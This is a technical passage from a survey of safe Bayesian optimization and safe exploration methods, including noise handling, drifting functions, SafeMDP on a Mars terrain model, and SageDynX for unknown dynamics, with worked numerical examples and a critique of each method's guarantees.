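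Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so LoSBO's proof doesn't cover it, but a large E makes failure unlikely. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and E = 0.3, the chance that at least one of 100 measurements exceeds the true value by more than E is about 13%. Measurements that are too low only slow the search. Raising E to 0.37 reduces this chance to 1%. The guarantee is then probabilistic, and the user has to know the shape of the noise distribution.

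Extreme errors are much more common with heavy-tailed noise. Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution near its centre, but it produces an error more than five standard deviations above the mean about once in 9,000 measurements, compared with once in 3.5 million for normal noise. No R satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition for this distribution, so the usual bands have no guarantee at any width. Some bandit algorithms handle heavy tails if the user can bound a suitable moment of the noise, but according to Tokmak and colleagues, these algorithms don't account for constraints or for noise that depends on the decision.

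Noise often depends on the decision, since a controller close to instability tends to give more variable results than a sluggish one. A noise level measured at the seed can then be far too low elsewhere. Suppose the user sets E to 0.05 because the noise at decision 1 never exceeds that value, but the noise at decision 7 can reach 0.5. If decision 7 has a true value of 0.6 and the user measures 1.1, the algorithm would certify decision 8. Using the worst noise level everywhere is safe but slows the search where there is less noise. Fiedler and colleagues note that LoSBO's proof also works with a separate bound for each decision and each round, but the user then has to know how the noise varies over untried decisions.

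### Simulating the noise

The scenario-programming method, which Tokmak and colleagues published in December 2025, covers all these kinds of noise if the user can simulate them. It still assumes a known norm bound B. In each round it does the following:

1. It takes the largest absolute value among its simulated noise values as the noise bound ε̄ₜ.
2. It computes the scaling factor βₜ = B + √(λₘₐₓ/η) · √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²), where η is the noise variance in the GP formulas and λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of Kₜ(Kₜ + ηI)⁻¹, which is always below 1.
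3. It certifies decisions from the lower confidence bounds, with B and the kernel distance in place of L and the ordinary distance. It then picks a decision as SafeOpt does, and stops when that decision's interval is narrower than the tolerance.

The theorem covers both safety and convergence to the reachable optimum. Each round's noise bound still has its own 10% chance of failing, but the band is more reliable than that, because the formula only requires the combined size of all the errors to be below the combined size of the bounds. For normal noise, the largest of 71 simulated values is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, which leaves a wide margin.

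The completeness result is weaker than it looks. Tokmak and colleagues say they have not established when the search ends in finite time, and that for it to do so, β must grow no faster than √t. But even √t is too fast, because the theorem requires t to exceed a multiple of βₜ²γₜ. Each round adds another noise bound to the sum in βₜ, so βₜ² grows at least in proportion to t, and running more rounds doesn't help to meet the condition.

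The formula allows for every error having the worst possible size and direction, so averaging does not reduce its allowance for noise. However often the learner repeats a measurement, the band extends at least about ε̄ to either side of the mean. Because the formula covers so many kinds of noise, its accuracy has a limit similar to LoSBO's.

One synthetic test used uniform noise of up to 0.001, and the new method performed about as well as SafeOpt with a standard band. In another, the noise followed a t-distribution scaled by the decision a, and the standard method tried unsafe decisions while the new one did not. However, the standard method was given an assumed noise level of R = 0.00001, while the actual noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22 at a = 1. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of underestimating the noise by a factor of thousands, and provides little evidence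 about heavy tails.

The team also tuned two controller parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm for 200 iterations. The reward rose and no trial violated the constraint, although the best rewards were close to the threshold. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times the user's tolerance of 0.001, so the stopping rule was almost impossible to meet. The team set the norm to 1, a value nobody could check for this robot.

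### Simulating the function as well

In April 2026, Tokmak and colleagues removed the norm bound too. Their function-based method assumes that the unknown function is a weighted sum of basis functions chosen by the user, with random weights from a distribution the user can simulate. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw random weights and random noise values.
2. Change the weights as little as possible so that the resulting function passes through the measurements minus the simulated noise.
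3. Repeat this many times, and take the lowest and highest values at each decision as the lower and upper bounds.
4. Certify every decision whose lower bound meets the threshold, and try the most uncertain candidate.

These bounds are reliable if the true function comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. In one example with 1,000 decisions, 674 simulated functions were enough for a 10% risk, and only 28 of them touched the bounds anywhere. If the true function is one more draw from that distribution, the chance that it goes outside the bounds somewhere is about 28 in 675, or 4%. An older rule that ignores how many functions touch the bounds would have required 21,338 simulated functions.

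The paper guarantees only per-round safety and has no completeness theorem. The guarantee's central assumption is that, after each measurement, the true function follows the same distribution as the adjusted simulations. This is hard to satisfy, because Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations' distribution generally differs from the one Bayes' rule gives. Even a user who chose exactly the right distribution of weights at the start could therefore not count on the stated 10%.

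In a synthetic test, the algorithm found the global maximum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe. The function came from the same family as the simulations, so the assumption was about as favourable as it could be. In the 20 safe trials on the Furuta pendulum, the algorithm searched a grid of 10,201 pairs of gains. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its reference position, and the pole within 45 degrees. The pole oscillated much less with the final gains.

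The method can also model functions with jumps, which have no Lipschitz constant on a continuous domain. In a demonstration with step-shaped basis functions, the bounds contained the true function after both 1 and 15 measurements. The bounds cover a jump in a region without data only if the simulated functions jump there often enough and far enough.

### Functions that drift

All these methods treat f as fixed, but it can change as a machine wears or a patient's condition changes. A certificate shows only that a decision was feasible when the learner measured it or its neighbour. SafeOpt and LoSBO never remove a decision from the certified set, so they keep certificates that no longer hold. If every value in the example fell by 0.05 per round, decision 7 would become infeasible after 13 rounds and the seed after 25. A GP that ignores time makes this worse because it treats old measurements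 as current, so its uncertainty shrinks around an outdated value.

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, adapt SafeOpt to gradual change. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, uses a kernel in which correlation falls with time as well as distance. The user must know how far any value can move between rounds t and t + 1, written L(t), in addition to the usual slope limit, norm bound and sub-Gaussian noise level. Before each round, the algorithm widens its old intervals by the possible drift. It certifies x′ from x only if

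ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ h,

and it applies this test afresh to every decision, including the seeds. The certified set can therefore shrink. If it becomes empty, the algorithm stops, and a plant that has to keep running then needs some other controller.

With probability at least 1 − δ, TVSafeOpt is safe in every round. Its optimality theorem applies only once the functions have stopped changing, and it adds the total drift over the whole run to the tolerance of the reachable set. Suppose the values in the example could move by 0.01 per round for 15 rounds and then settled at those in the original table. The total drift is 0.15, so the theorem guarantees about 1.5 instead of 2.4. If the total drift is above 0.2, it guarantees no more than the seed.

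In a synthetic test, the safe region moved back and forth and at times left the starting point outside. SafeOpt kept treating that point as safe, while TVSafeOpt stopped doing so. TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the optimum was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's. The second test simulated three gas compressors whose load and condition changed. TVSafeOpt's certified sets included 73.9% fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's, but still included some. They also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's total shortfall was 74.9% higher. Because Lipschitz constants are difficult to estimate, Li and colleagues also describe a version without them, which uses only the kernel to describe the drift. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) applies a similar kernel to agents that move between states.

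If the drift never stops, no learner can settle on a final answer, so the natural goal is a small average shortfall. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, prove such a result for GP-UCB without safety constraints. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the average shortfall with a squared exponential kernel grows like the fourth root of the drift rate, so the drift must be 16 times slower to halve the bound. Their proof uses confidence bands that hold for each round separately, which is enough to bound an average but not to guarantee joint safety across rounds.

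A limit on the change per round doesn't work for abrupt changes, because it would have to be so large that nothing could stay certified as safe. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) instead assumes that the system stays the same for some minimum time between changes. Its algorithm runs SafeOpt and compares each measurement with the GP's prediction. If the difference is too large, the algorithm switches to a backup controller, discards all data and starts again.

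The algorithm is safe if the backup works under all conditions, every relevant change triggers the switch, and the setting in use when the change happens doesn't cause a failure before the switch. The last condition is necessary because the algorithm can detect a change only after running an experiment under the new conditions. Detection is hardest during exploration, when the algorithm deliberately tries uncertain settings. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and typical choices for the other constants, the trigger in round 10 requires a difference of about 1.6 if the GP's standard deviation is 0.3, but only about 0.5 if it is 0.03. In the example, a drop from 1.2 to −0.3 at an uncertain setting would go unnoticed. On a small real quadcopter, Holzapfel and colleagues found that SafeOpt could fail after a change, both while searching and after choosing a controller, whereas their algorithm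 stayed safe.

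## Exploration where actions change the state

An algorithm that tunes a controller can try pairs of gains in any order, because each trial starts afresh. But a rover has to drive to every place it measures, and where it can go next depends on where it is now. Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state and a rule for which state comes next. Most of the methods in this section assume that this rule is known, though the outcome of an action may be random, and that the set of safe states is unknown.

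Suppose a learner moves through six cells with these safety values, and the threshold is 0:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A: 1.4 | B: 1.3 | C: 0.5 |
| Bottom | D: 1.2 | E: 0.6 | F: −0.3 |

Neighbouring values differ by at most 1, so L = 1 is correct if distance is the number of steps between cells. The learner can move both ways between neighbouring cells, except that a ledge lets it drop from B to C but not climb back. C is feasible, but its only other neighbour is F, which is infeasible, so the learner can't leave C without entering an infeasible cell.

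If the cells were independent decisions, SafeOpt could start from A, certify every cell except F as safe, and try C without harm. But a learner that has to travel between cells can't leave C safely. If it can stay in C, it remains safe but never visits a new cell, so its search may be incomplete. If it has to keep moving, as an aeroplane does, it must enter F, so the search is also unsafe.

A learner that moves between states therefore needs two more conditions. A state is safely reachable if a path through safe states leads to it from the states already certified, and returnable if a safe path leads from it back to them. If the ledge faced the other way, so that the learner could move from C to B but not from B to C, C would be returnable but not safely reachable, because the only way in would be through F.

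### SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built both conditions into SafeOpt's reachability operator. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes finitely many states and a known, deterministic transition rule. Let next(s, a) be the state to which action a leads from state s, and let r be the unknown safety function. For a set S of certified states, they define

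R_safe(S) = S ∪ { s : r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S }

R_reach(S) = S ∪ { s : s = next(s′, a) for some s′ in S and some action a }

R_ret(U, S) = S ∪ { s in U : next(s, a) is in S for some action a }.

R_safe is the Lipschitz rule from SafeOpt. R_reach adds the states that are one move away, and R_ret adds the states in U from which one move leads back to S. Repeating R_ret until nothing changes gives R̄_ret(U, S), the states that can get back to S by a path of any length through U. A state must pass all three tests:

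R_ε(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S).

The reachable set is found by applying R_ε repeatedly, starting from the seed set, until the set stops growing. In the grid, with ε = 0 and seed A, the first step adds B and D. In the second step, the value 1.3 at B certifies both C and E, and the learner can reach both in one move. E passes the return test because it leads back to B. C leads only to F, which nothing certifies, so C fails. The reachable set is {A, B, D, E}, one cell smaller than SafeOpt's.

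SafeMDP runs the same tests with lower confidence bounds in place of r(s′) − ε. In each round it picks the possible expander with the widest confidence interval, travels there by the shortest certified path and takes a measurement. It stops when the intervals of all possible expanders are narrower than ε. The seeds must be feasible, and the learner must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the seed set, so a single feasible state where the learner can wait is enough.

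The theorem uses SafeOpt's 2015 assumptions on the slope, the norm and the noise, with the same scaling factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the route is feasible, including those the learner only passes through. After at most t\* measurements, the certified set also contains the whole ε-reachable set and nothing outside the reachable set for ε = 0. The formula for t\* is nearly the same as before, with the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| instead of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. t\* limits the number of measurements but not the driving between them, which can be long because the most uncertain state may be at the far end of the map.

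The new part of the proof shows that the learner can travel safely between any two states in its set. Each state passed the return test when it was added, so a safe path leads from it to an older part of the set, from there to a still older part, and eventually to a seed. The reachability test provides paths in the other direction. Completeness holds because, once the relevant intervals are narrower than ε, the learner has certified everything that R_safe would add, including the return paths that the definition of the reachable set relies on. A state that belongs in that set therefore can't fail the return test for lack of information.

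### The rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre cells. The simulated rover could move in four directions and climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. SafeMDP assumes known transitions, but nobody knows in advance which climbs will succeed. The team therefore treated the terrain as flat in the transition model, so that every move leads to the intended cell, and counted a climb that is too steep as a safety violation. Safety then depends on the direction of travel, since the rover may be able to descend a slope that it can't climb. To represent this, they added an intermediate state for each action, with its own safety value.

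The safety value of a move was the drop in height, and the threshold corresponded to a climb of 25 degrees, or 0.47 metres per cell. The gap between 25 and 30 degrees left a margin of 0.11 metres, about one and a half times the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The map had a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover couldn't leave once it entered.

In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. The other methods show what each part contributes:

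- A version without the return test soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
- A version that required a way back but ignored the safety threshold drove across the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action, because every cell is reachable in the flat model.
- A version that measured the most uncertain certified move, whether or not it could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.
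- Random exploration eventually attempted an unsafe action.

These results come from one map, and the theorem doesn't cover them. The team certified moves directly from the GP's error bars and fixed β at 2, which they say aims at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel settings to get both safety and good exploration at this grid resolution.

If the transition model is wrong, SafeMDP's return test can accept a trap. In the six-cell grid, if the model wrongly allowed a climb from C to B, the learner would accept C, since B is safe. More measurements of the safety function wouldn't correct this, because the mistake is in the transition model. The opposite error would reduce only completeness. If the model wrongly showed no way out of E, the learner would leave E unexplored.

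### Returning with a set probability

Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, which came four years before SafeMDP, allows for uncertain transitions. The agent has a belief, a probability distribution over possible transition rules. Someone may recall the agent at a random time, and it must then return to its home state. A policy is safe at the 98% level if some return policy brings the agent home with probability at least 98%, averaged over the belief, the recall time and any randomness in the moves.

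This definition applies to policies because a state can be safe to visit once but not repeatedly. If each crossing of an icy patch has a 2% chance of stranding the rover, one crossing meets the 98% level, but ten crossings leave only an 82% chance of getting home. The agent must also be able to choose the return policy using only what it knows. If the way back is either up or left and the wrong choice is fatal, knowing that one of them works doesn't help the agent.

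Planning with average transition probabilities is also not enough. Suppose the only way home is open with probability 80% and otherwise blocked for good. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 80%, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. In reality, there is a 20% chance that it never gets home, however often it tries.

Deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a lower bound on the probability of return. They plan with the average transitions but subtract a penalty for each uncertain move, equal to 2p(1 − p) if the move either always works, with probability p, or never does. In the example the penalty is 0.32 per attempt, so the estimated probability v of getting home satisfies

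v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The true value is 0.8, so the method doubles the risk of failure and may reject a policy that is safe enough.

They simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres in the same region of Mars, with cells of 20 metres, for 15,000 steps. This rover could climb only 5 degrees but could measure heights from a distance. The table shows how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as a drop in entropy:

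| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Planning with average transitions gave equally poor results, even with the requirement set at 98%. A requirement of 100% made exploration impossible, since no route was certain to lead back.

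Unlike SafeMDP, this method has no proof that it will explore completely. Its safety guarantee is Bayesian, so it averages over the terrains the agent considers possible. If the agent's beliefs are wrong, the stated 98% may not apply to the rover's actual terrain. The agent also replans after every step, and Turchetta and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to each step separately. SafeMDP's guarantee covers the whole run and takes less computation, but it requires the user to know where each action leads.

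### Planning a round trip in continuous space

Dividing space into cells works for a rover that can stop after each metre, but a moving car's state also includes its speed and heading, and a fine grid over all of these would be enormous. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, replace the grid with a plan for a round trip. They assume a known differential equation for how the state responds to the inputs, and an unknown constraint q(x) ≥ 0 that must hold at every moment.

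The learner has a safe set Xₙ in which it can remain indefinitely, such as a parking place. After n measurements, it searches for a trajectory with the following properties:

- It starts in Xₙ and ends in Xₙ after a time T, called the horizon.
- The lower confidence bound on q is at least 0 all along it.
- It passes through a point where the confidence interval is at least ε wide.

The learner drives to that point, takes a measurement, completes the trip and plans again. It stops when no such trajectory exists. The reachable set now consists of all points that the system can visit on a safe round trip within the horizon. A short horizon can shrink this set, much as a coarse tolerance does. In the six-cell grid, a trip from A to E and back takes four moves, so a learner that must always return to A within two moves can't visit E. It could if the safe set grew to include B. The method allows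 the safe set to grow if the learner can travel safely between any two points in it within a limited time T_c.

The bound on the number of measurements no longer depends on the size of the reachable set. Every measurement is taken where the interval is at least ε wide, and the information-gain argument from SafeOpt limits the sum of all squared widths to C₁βγ. After n measurements, therefore,

nε² ≤ C₁βₙγₙ.

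SafeOpt's proof restarts this count whenever the certified set grows, whereas here one count covers the whole run. With the numbers used for SafeOpt (ε = 0.1, γ = 5 and β = 4.84), the limit is about 4,200 measurements instead of 38,000. If each measurement takes a one-second round trip from a single parking place, that would take 70 minutes. As with SafeOpt, βγ must grow more slowly than n.

The completeness theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner eventually certifies every point it could visit on a round trip along which q is always at least ε. To see why, suppose the learner stopped without certifying such a point. The trip to that point starts inside the certified region and must leave it somewhere. Where it leaves, the lower bound on q is 0, and the upper bound is at least ε because q itself is. The interval is therefore at least ε wide, so the learner would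 have measured there instead of stopping.

This step assumes that the learner can drive to the edge of the certified region and still return. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate only anticlockwise, with an unknown obstacle somewhere on its circle. To learn more about the obstacle, the learner must move the pendulum towards the edge of the certified region, but the pendulum can't turn back from there. The learner stays safe because it never starts a trip it can't complete, but it never finishes exploring. Systems that can correct their course in any direction with small changes in input don't have this problem. Prajapat and colleagues include cars, wheeled robots and drones among these systems.

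Returning to the safe set after every measurement wastes time, so a version called SageMPC plans the next trip from wherever the learner is and goes back only if it finds nothing informative within range. Like GoOSE, it can restrict exploration to what a particular goal requires. Simulations with a small wheeled robot covered two tasks, each with ten random environments and four runs per environment. All versions explored the whole reachable region in one task and got as close to the goal as they safely could in the other, without safety violations. SageMPC was faster than the version that always returned, and knowing the true Lipschitz constant made it faster still.

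In further simulations, a car had to find its way around unknown obstacles. Its safe set contained every certified position where it could stand still, so a return path only had to bring the car to a stop. This allowed a short planning horizon, and the slowest plan took 0.26 seconds to compute. When the goal was unsafe, the car settled at the best point it could safely reach, without exploring the entire area.

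All these tests used a fixed β of 3 and constraints drawn from a GP. The program checked the constraint only at separate points along each trajectory, and its solver searches locally, so it can miss an informative trajectory. The simulated vehicles followed the assumed equations, but a real car may not. Suppose the plan assumes that a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 m/s² and so stops in 10 metres. If the car manages only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres, and the plan doesn't guarantee that the last 2.5 metres are safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) extends the guarantee to systems whose equations the learner doesn't know at the start.

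### When the outcome of a move is random

A rover on sand may slide into a neighbouring cell even if its model of the terrain is correct. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner knows the probability of each outcome but not which states are safe. With finitely many states, the return test requires a policy that returns the learner to its certified set with probability 1 without ever leaving the states certified as feasible. The return may take arbitrarily long, because a slip can always set the learner back.

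The algorithm finds the states that pass by keeping those with an action that might lead towards the certified set and cannot leave the candidate set. Removing a state can make an action at another state unsafe, so the algorithm repeats the test until it removes no more states. A similar test for arrival requires every possible outcome of a move to be acceptable, including unintended ones.

Slips can greatly shrink the reachable set. Suppose that in the six-cell grid a move sometimes ends in a cell diagonally ahead of the learner. A move from A to either B or D could then end in E. The value 1.4 at A certifies B and D but not E, which is two steps away, so the learner can't leave A. If the value at A were 2.0, it would certify E too, and the learner could explore {A, B, D, E} as before. The learner would still have to avoid moving down from B to E, since that move could end in F.

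These tests depend only on which outcomes are possible, so their results are the same whether a slip has a probability of 1% or 30%. A wrong probability affects how long the return takes, but not the safety argument. Leaving out a possible outcome is more serious, because the learner may then slide into a state it never checked.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials in eight simulated environments where a robot had to reach a goal region. Each move ended in the intended cell 35% of the time and otherwise in one of the two diagonal cells next to it. Their method reached the goal in every trial without violating the constraint. GoOSE assumes that moves go as planned. It reached the goal in 35% of trials and violated the constraint in the other 65%, even though the team let it check the predicted next state and replan before each move.

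In continuous space, the method models the error in each move as normally distributed, which makes every outcome possible, so the strict tests would rule out every move. It instead estimates the distribution of safety values where the robot might land and requires a margin of β standard deviations. It also drops the return test. In 425 runs, it reached the goal 70% of the time and violated the constraint 7% of the time, compared with 42% and 50% for GoOSE. The remaining 23% of its runs did neither, as expected of a method that can get stuck.

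A variant lowers β whenever the robot finds nowhere left to explore, but never below 1.45. At that minimum, the risk under the model is about 7% per move. This variant raised the success rate to 88% and the violation rate to 10%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen GP settings. They do not prove a completeness theorem for either version.

They also used randomness to stand in for dynamics the robot didn't know. A simulated arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any by more than about 18 degrees. The method treated the unknown effects of contact as noise in the arm's movement, with a variance that the user set in advance. At a variance of 0.000175, it succeeded in 82% of 55 trials and violated the constraint in 4%. At 0.0002, it had no violations, but its success rate fell to 76%. A version that ignored randomness succeeded in 36%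 and violated the constraint in 51%. A real arm pushing weighted crisp tins also reached its goal safely in both arrangements tested. However, the method has no rule for choosing the variance for objects nobody has pushed before.

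## Exploration with unknown dynamics

A learner that knows its dynamics can choose a place it is uncertain about, go there and measure it, but a learner with unknown dynamics can't be sure of arriving. If the car in the earlier braking example may brake at anywhere from 4 to 6 metres per second squared, the place where it stops to measure can vary by about four metres. Errors also build up over a plan, because if the first step is predicted wrongly, the second step starts from the wrong place. SafeOpt, SafeMDP and the round-trip planner of Prajapat and colleagues all take measurements exactly where planned, and their completeness proofs depend on this.

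Four of the five researchers behind that planner removed this requirement in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. They consider systems of the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + e(k),

where x is the state, u the input and e noise that never exceeds a known bound η. The limits on states and inputs are now known, while f is not. The learner gathers all its data on one continuous trajectory, and nobody resets the system.

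### Safe under every model, informative under one

The learner models each component of f with a GP. Its set of plausible dynamics contains every function that lies inside all the confidence bands so far. A policy here is a plan for H steps that chooses each input from the current state. The method sorts policies with two definitions:

- A policy is pessimistically safe if it respects all limits and ends in a known safe set under every plausible model, whatever the noise.
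- A policy is optimistically safe if it does so under at least one plausible model, with a margin ε to spare.

If the plausible set contains the true dynamics, every pessimistically safe policy is safe under the true dynamics, and every policy that is safe under them with margin ε is also optimistically safe. The learner executes only pessimistically safe policies. Among these, it looks for one that passes through an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. It executes that policy, records every transition, updates the GPs and searches again, until no such policy exists.

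Even if the car never reaches the uncertain state, the learner still measures an uncertain transition. If the car ends up far from the predicted route, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and it can only have been badly wrong where the band was wide. If the car stays close to the predicted route, it passes near the uncertain state, where the band is almost as wide as at the state itself.

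A numerical example shows why at least one measurement on the car's actual route must be informative. Suppose that there is no noise, that the true next state changes at most as fast as the current one (L = 1), and that the band's width changes at most half as fast (L_w = 0.5). A measurement counts as informative if the band there is at least 0.01 wide. The plan aims for a state three steps ahead where the width is 0.034. If every band on the actual route were narrower than 0.01, the car would be less than 0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²) = 0.0475 from the planned state after three steps. The band at its actual position would then be at least 0.034 − 0.5 × 0.0475 wide, which is just over 0.01 and contradicts the assumption.

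### How far ahead the learner can plan

In general, the plan must aim for a width ε_d that is larger than ε_c, the width that counts as informative. The main text of the paper gives the relation as

ε_d = ε_c + L_w L_H (ε_c + η), with L_H = 1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1).

The proof in the appendix uses a larger sum, with powers of L + L_w in place of powers of L. For plans of 20 steps with L_w = 0.5 and ε_c = η = 0.001, the two versions give very different tolerances:

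| L | ε_d, main text | ε_d, as proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 6.6 | 1,049 |

The proof needs the larger sum because it assumes the slope limit L only for the true dynamics, and other plausible models may be steeper. The smaller sum would be enough if the planner considered only models that also satisfy this limit.

A large tolerance makes the guarantee empty. The theorem assumes a prior standard deviation of at most 1, so with the multiplier of 2.2 from the SafeOpt example, no band is wider than 4.4 at the start. A learner that only looks for bands at least 6.6 wide would therefore stop before its first trip.

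If there is no noise, the learner can compensate with a smaller ε_c. With L = 0.9, the proved formula gives ε_d = 0.01 when ε_c is about 0.00001. But the limit on the number of trips grows like 1/ε_c², so reducing ε_c from 0.001 to this value raises the limit by a factor of about 11,000, even if β and γ stay the same. The sums stay small only if L + L_w is below 1, which requires policies that steadily correct deviations. A 2020 analysis by Kakade and colleagues avoids exponential growth with the horizon, but it has no safety constraints. In linear systems, its assumption amounts to L < 1 in a suitable measure of distance.

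### What the exploration theorem promises

The first theorem states that the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The system respects its limits at every step.
- Exploration ends after at most n\* trips, where n\* is the largest number with n\*ε_c² ≤ Cβγ and C = 8H/log(1 + H/σ²).
- At the end, the learner can certify every connected policy that is safe on the true system with margin ε. It may first need a few steps to move to that policy's starting point within the safe set.

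With H = 20 and the values used for the round-trip planner (a tolerance of 0.1, σ = 0.1, γ = 5 and β = 4.84), the bound is about 51,000 trips, compared with 4,200 measurements when the dynamics are known. It is higher because the learner updates its model only after each trip, and the proof relies on only one informative measurement per trip.

The margin ε can't be arbitrarily small if there is noise, because noise disturbs every step no matter how well the learner knows f. The smallest possible margin is proportional to η. With L = 0.5, L_w = 0.1, H = 20 and η = 0.001, it is about 0.0045, provided that a change in the state changes a policy's action by at most the same amount. With L = 0.9 and L_w = 0.5, it is about 8,700. No policy stays that far from its limits, so the theorem would guarantee only safety.

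A policy is connected if it can be changed gradually into one that the learner has already certified, with every policy in between also safe. Suppose a car's only safe set is a parking place beside a track that circles a barrier. A full lap may be safe, but gradually changing it into staying parked would send the car through the barrier, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner ever certifies the lap. If the safe set included every point where the car can stand still, the learner could extend its trips bit by bit until they covered the whole track.

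### SageDynX

Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if the learner only needs to do one task well. The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore explores only as much as the task requires. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes the highest reward that any optimistically safe policy could earn under any plausible model.
2. It computes the highest reward that a pessimistically safe policy is guaranteed to earn.
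3. If the second value is close enough to the first, it returns to the safe set and adopts the pessimistic policy.
4. Otherwise, it plans a pessimistically safe trip through an uncertain state, preferably one relevant to the task. It follows the plan until it has taken an informative measurement, then plans again from wherever it is.

As in SageMPC, the learner always has a safe way back but uses it during exploration only if it finds nothing informative within range.

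According to the second theorem, SageDynX is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ and stops after at most n\* rounds. Its final policy earns a reward within Kε of that of the best connected policy that keeps margin ε, starting from the best point in the safe set. The constant K contains further sums of powers of L, so it can be large too. The comparison covers only the reward over H steps, and a policy that does well over those steps may leave the system in a bad state afterwards.

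### Which guarantee each assumption supports

| Assumption | What can fail without it |
|---|---|
| Correct kernel and bound on the RKHS norm of each component of f | Safety and completeness |
| Correct bound on the noise | Safety and completeness |
| Lipschitz dynamics, policies and band widths | Completeness, and the safety of SageDynX's final policy |
| A safe set that the system can stay in under every plausible model | Safety and completeness |
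| The ability to reach any point in the safe set within a fixed time | Completeness |
| Slow growth of information | Completeness |
| Dynamics known to within ε_c inside the safe set (second theorem only) | Near-optimal reward, and the safety of SageDynX's final policy |

As with SafeOpt, a norm bound that is too low can make exploration unsafe, and one that is too high can slow or stop it. A bound that is too low can also make the learner rule out the best policy by mistake.

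The Lipschitz constants determine how uncertain a state must be for a plan to aim for it. They don't affect safety, because the learner checks each plan directly against the plausible models. If L is too low, the learner may keep making trips from which it learns almost nothing, and the limit on the number of trips no longer holds. If L is too high, the learner stops too early.

The system must be able to stay in the safe set indefinitely, because every plan ends there and the learner may not find another plan. Being able to move around inside the set matters only for completeness, since a learner that can't reach the starting point of a good policy remains safe but can't use that policy.

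The growth condition (βγ must grow more slowly than the number of trips) ensures only that exploration ends. It is hard to satisfy for rough functions because the GP's inputs include the state and the control. A car with four state variables and two controls has six inputs, so the condition from SafeOpt requires a Matérn kernel with ν above 3.

The last assumption is necessary because SageDynX calculates its final policy for a particular starting point. If the dynamics inside the safe set are poorly known, SageDynX may miss that point by more than its safety margin allows. The final policy can then violate a limit, even though every exploratory trip was safe.

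### How many samples any method needs

The paper also proves a lower limit on the number of samples that any algorithm needs in the worst case. The proof considers a system whose next state depends only on the input, and whose reward is that next state. Finding the best policy is then the same as finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, and existing lower limits for that problem apply. To come within ε of the best reward, a learner needs at least on the order of

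(σ²/ε²) (log(B/ε))^(d/2) samples for the squared exponential kernel, and

(σ²/ε²) (B/ε)^(d/ν) samples for a Matérn kernel,

where the theorem takes d to be the number of state variables. With four state variables and ν = 5/2, halving ε multiplies the second limit by 12.

For the squared exponential kernel, SageDynX needs at most on the order of (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))^(2d) samples. This upper bound matches the lower bound except for the power of the logarithm, but the difference can be large. With d = 4, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the logarithmic factor is about 200,000 in the upper bound and 21 in the lower one. The upper bound also omits constants that can grow exponentially with the planning horizon.

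### Racing and flying

In the main experiments, a simulated racing car followed a line around a track between two elliptical barriers, and a simulated drone traced a heart shape in a steady wind. Each experiment had ten runs with different random seeds. One comparison method used only the data available at the start. Another explored for the first 1,000 steps with the car, or 500 with the drone, before pursuing the reward. The team measured each vehicle's distance from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics, and summed these distances over the run. SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the others' in both tasks, and the team saw no constraint violations. For the car, planning took about 32 milliseconds, roughly half the time between two control inputs.

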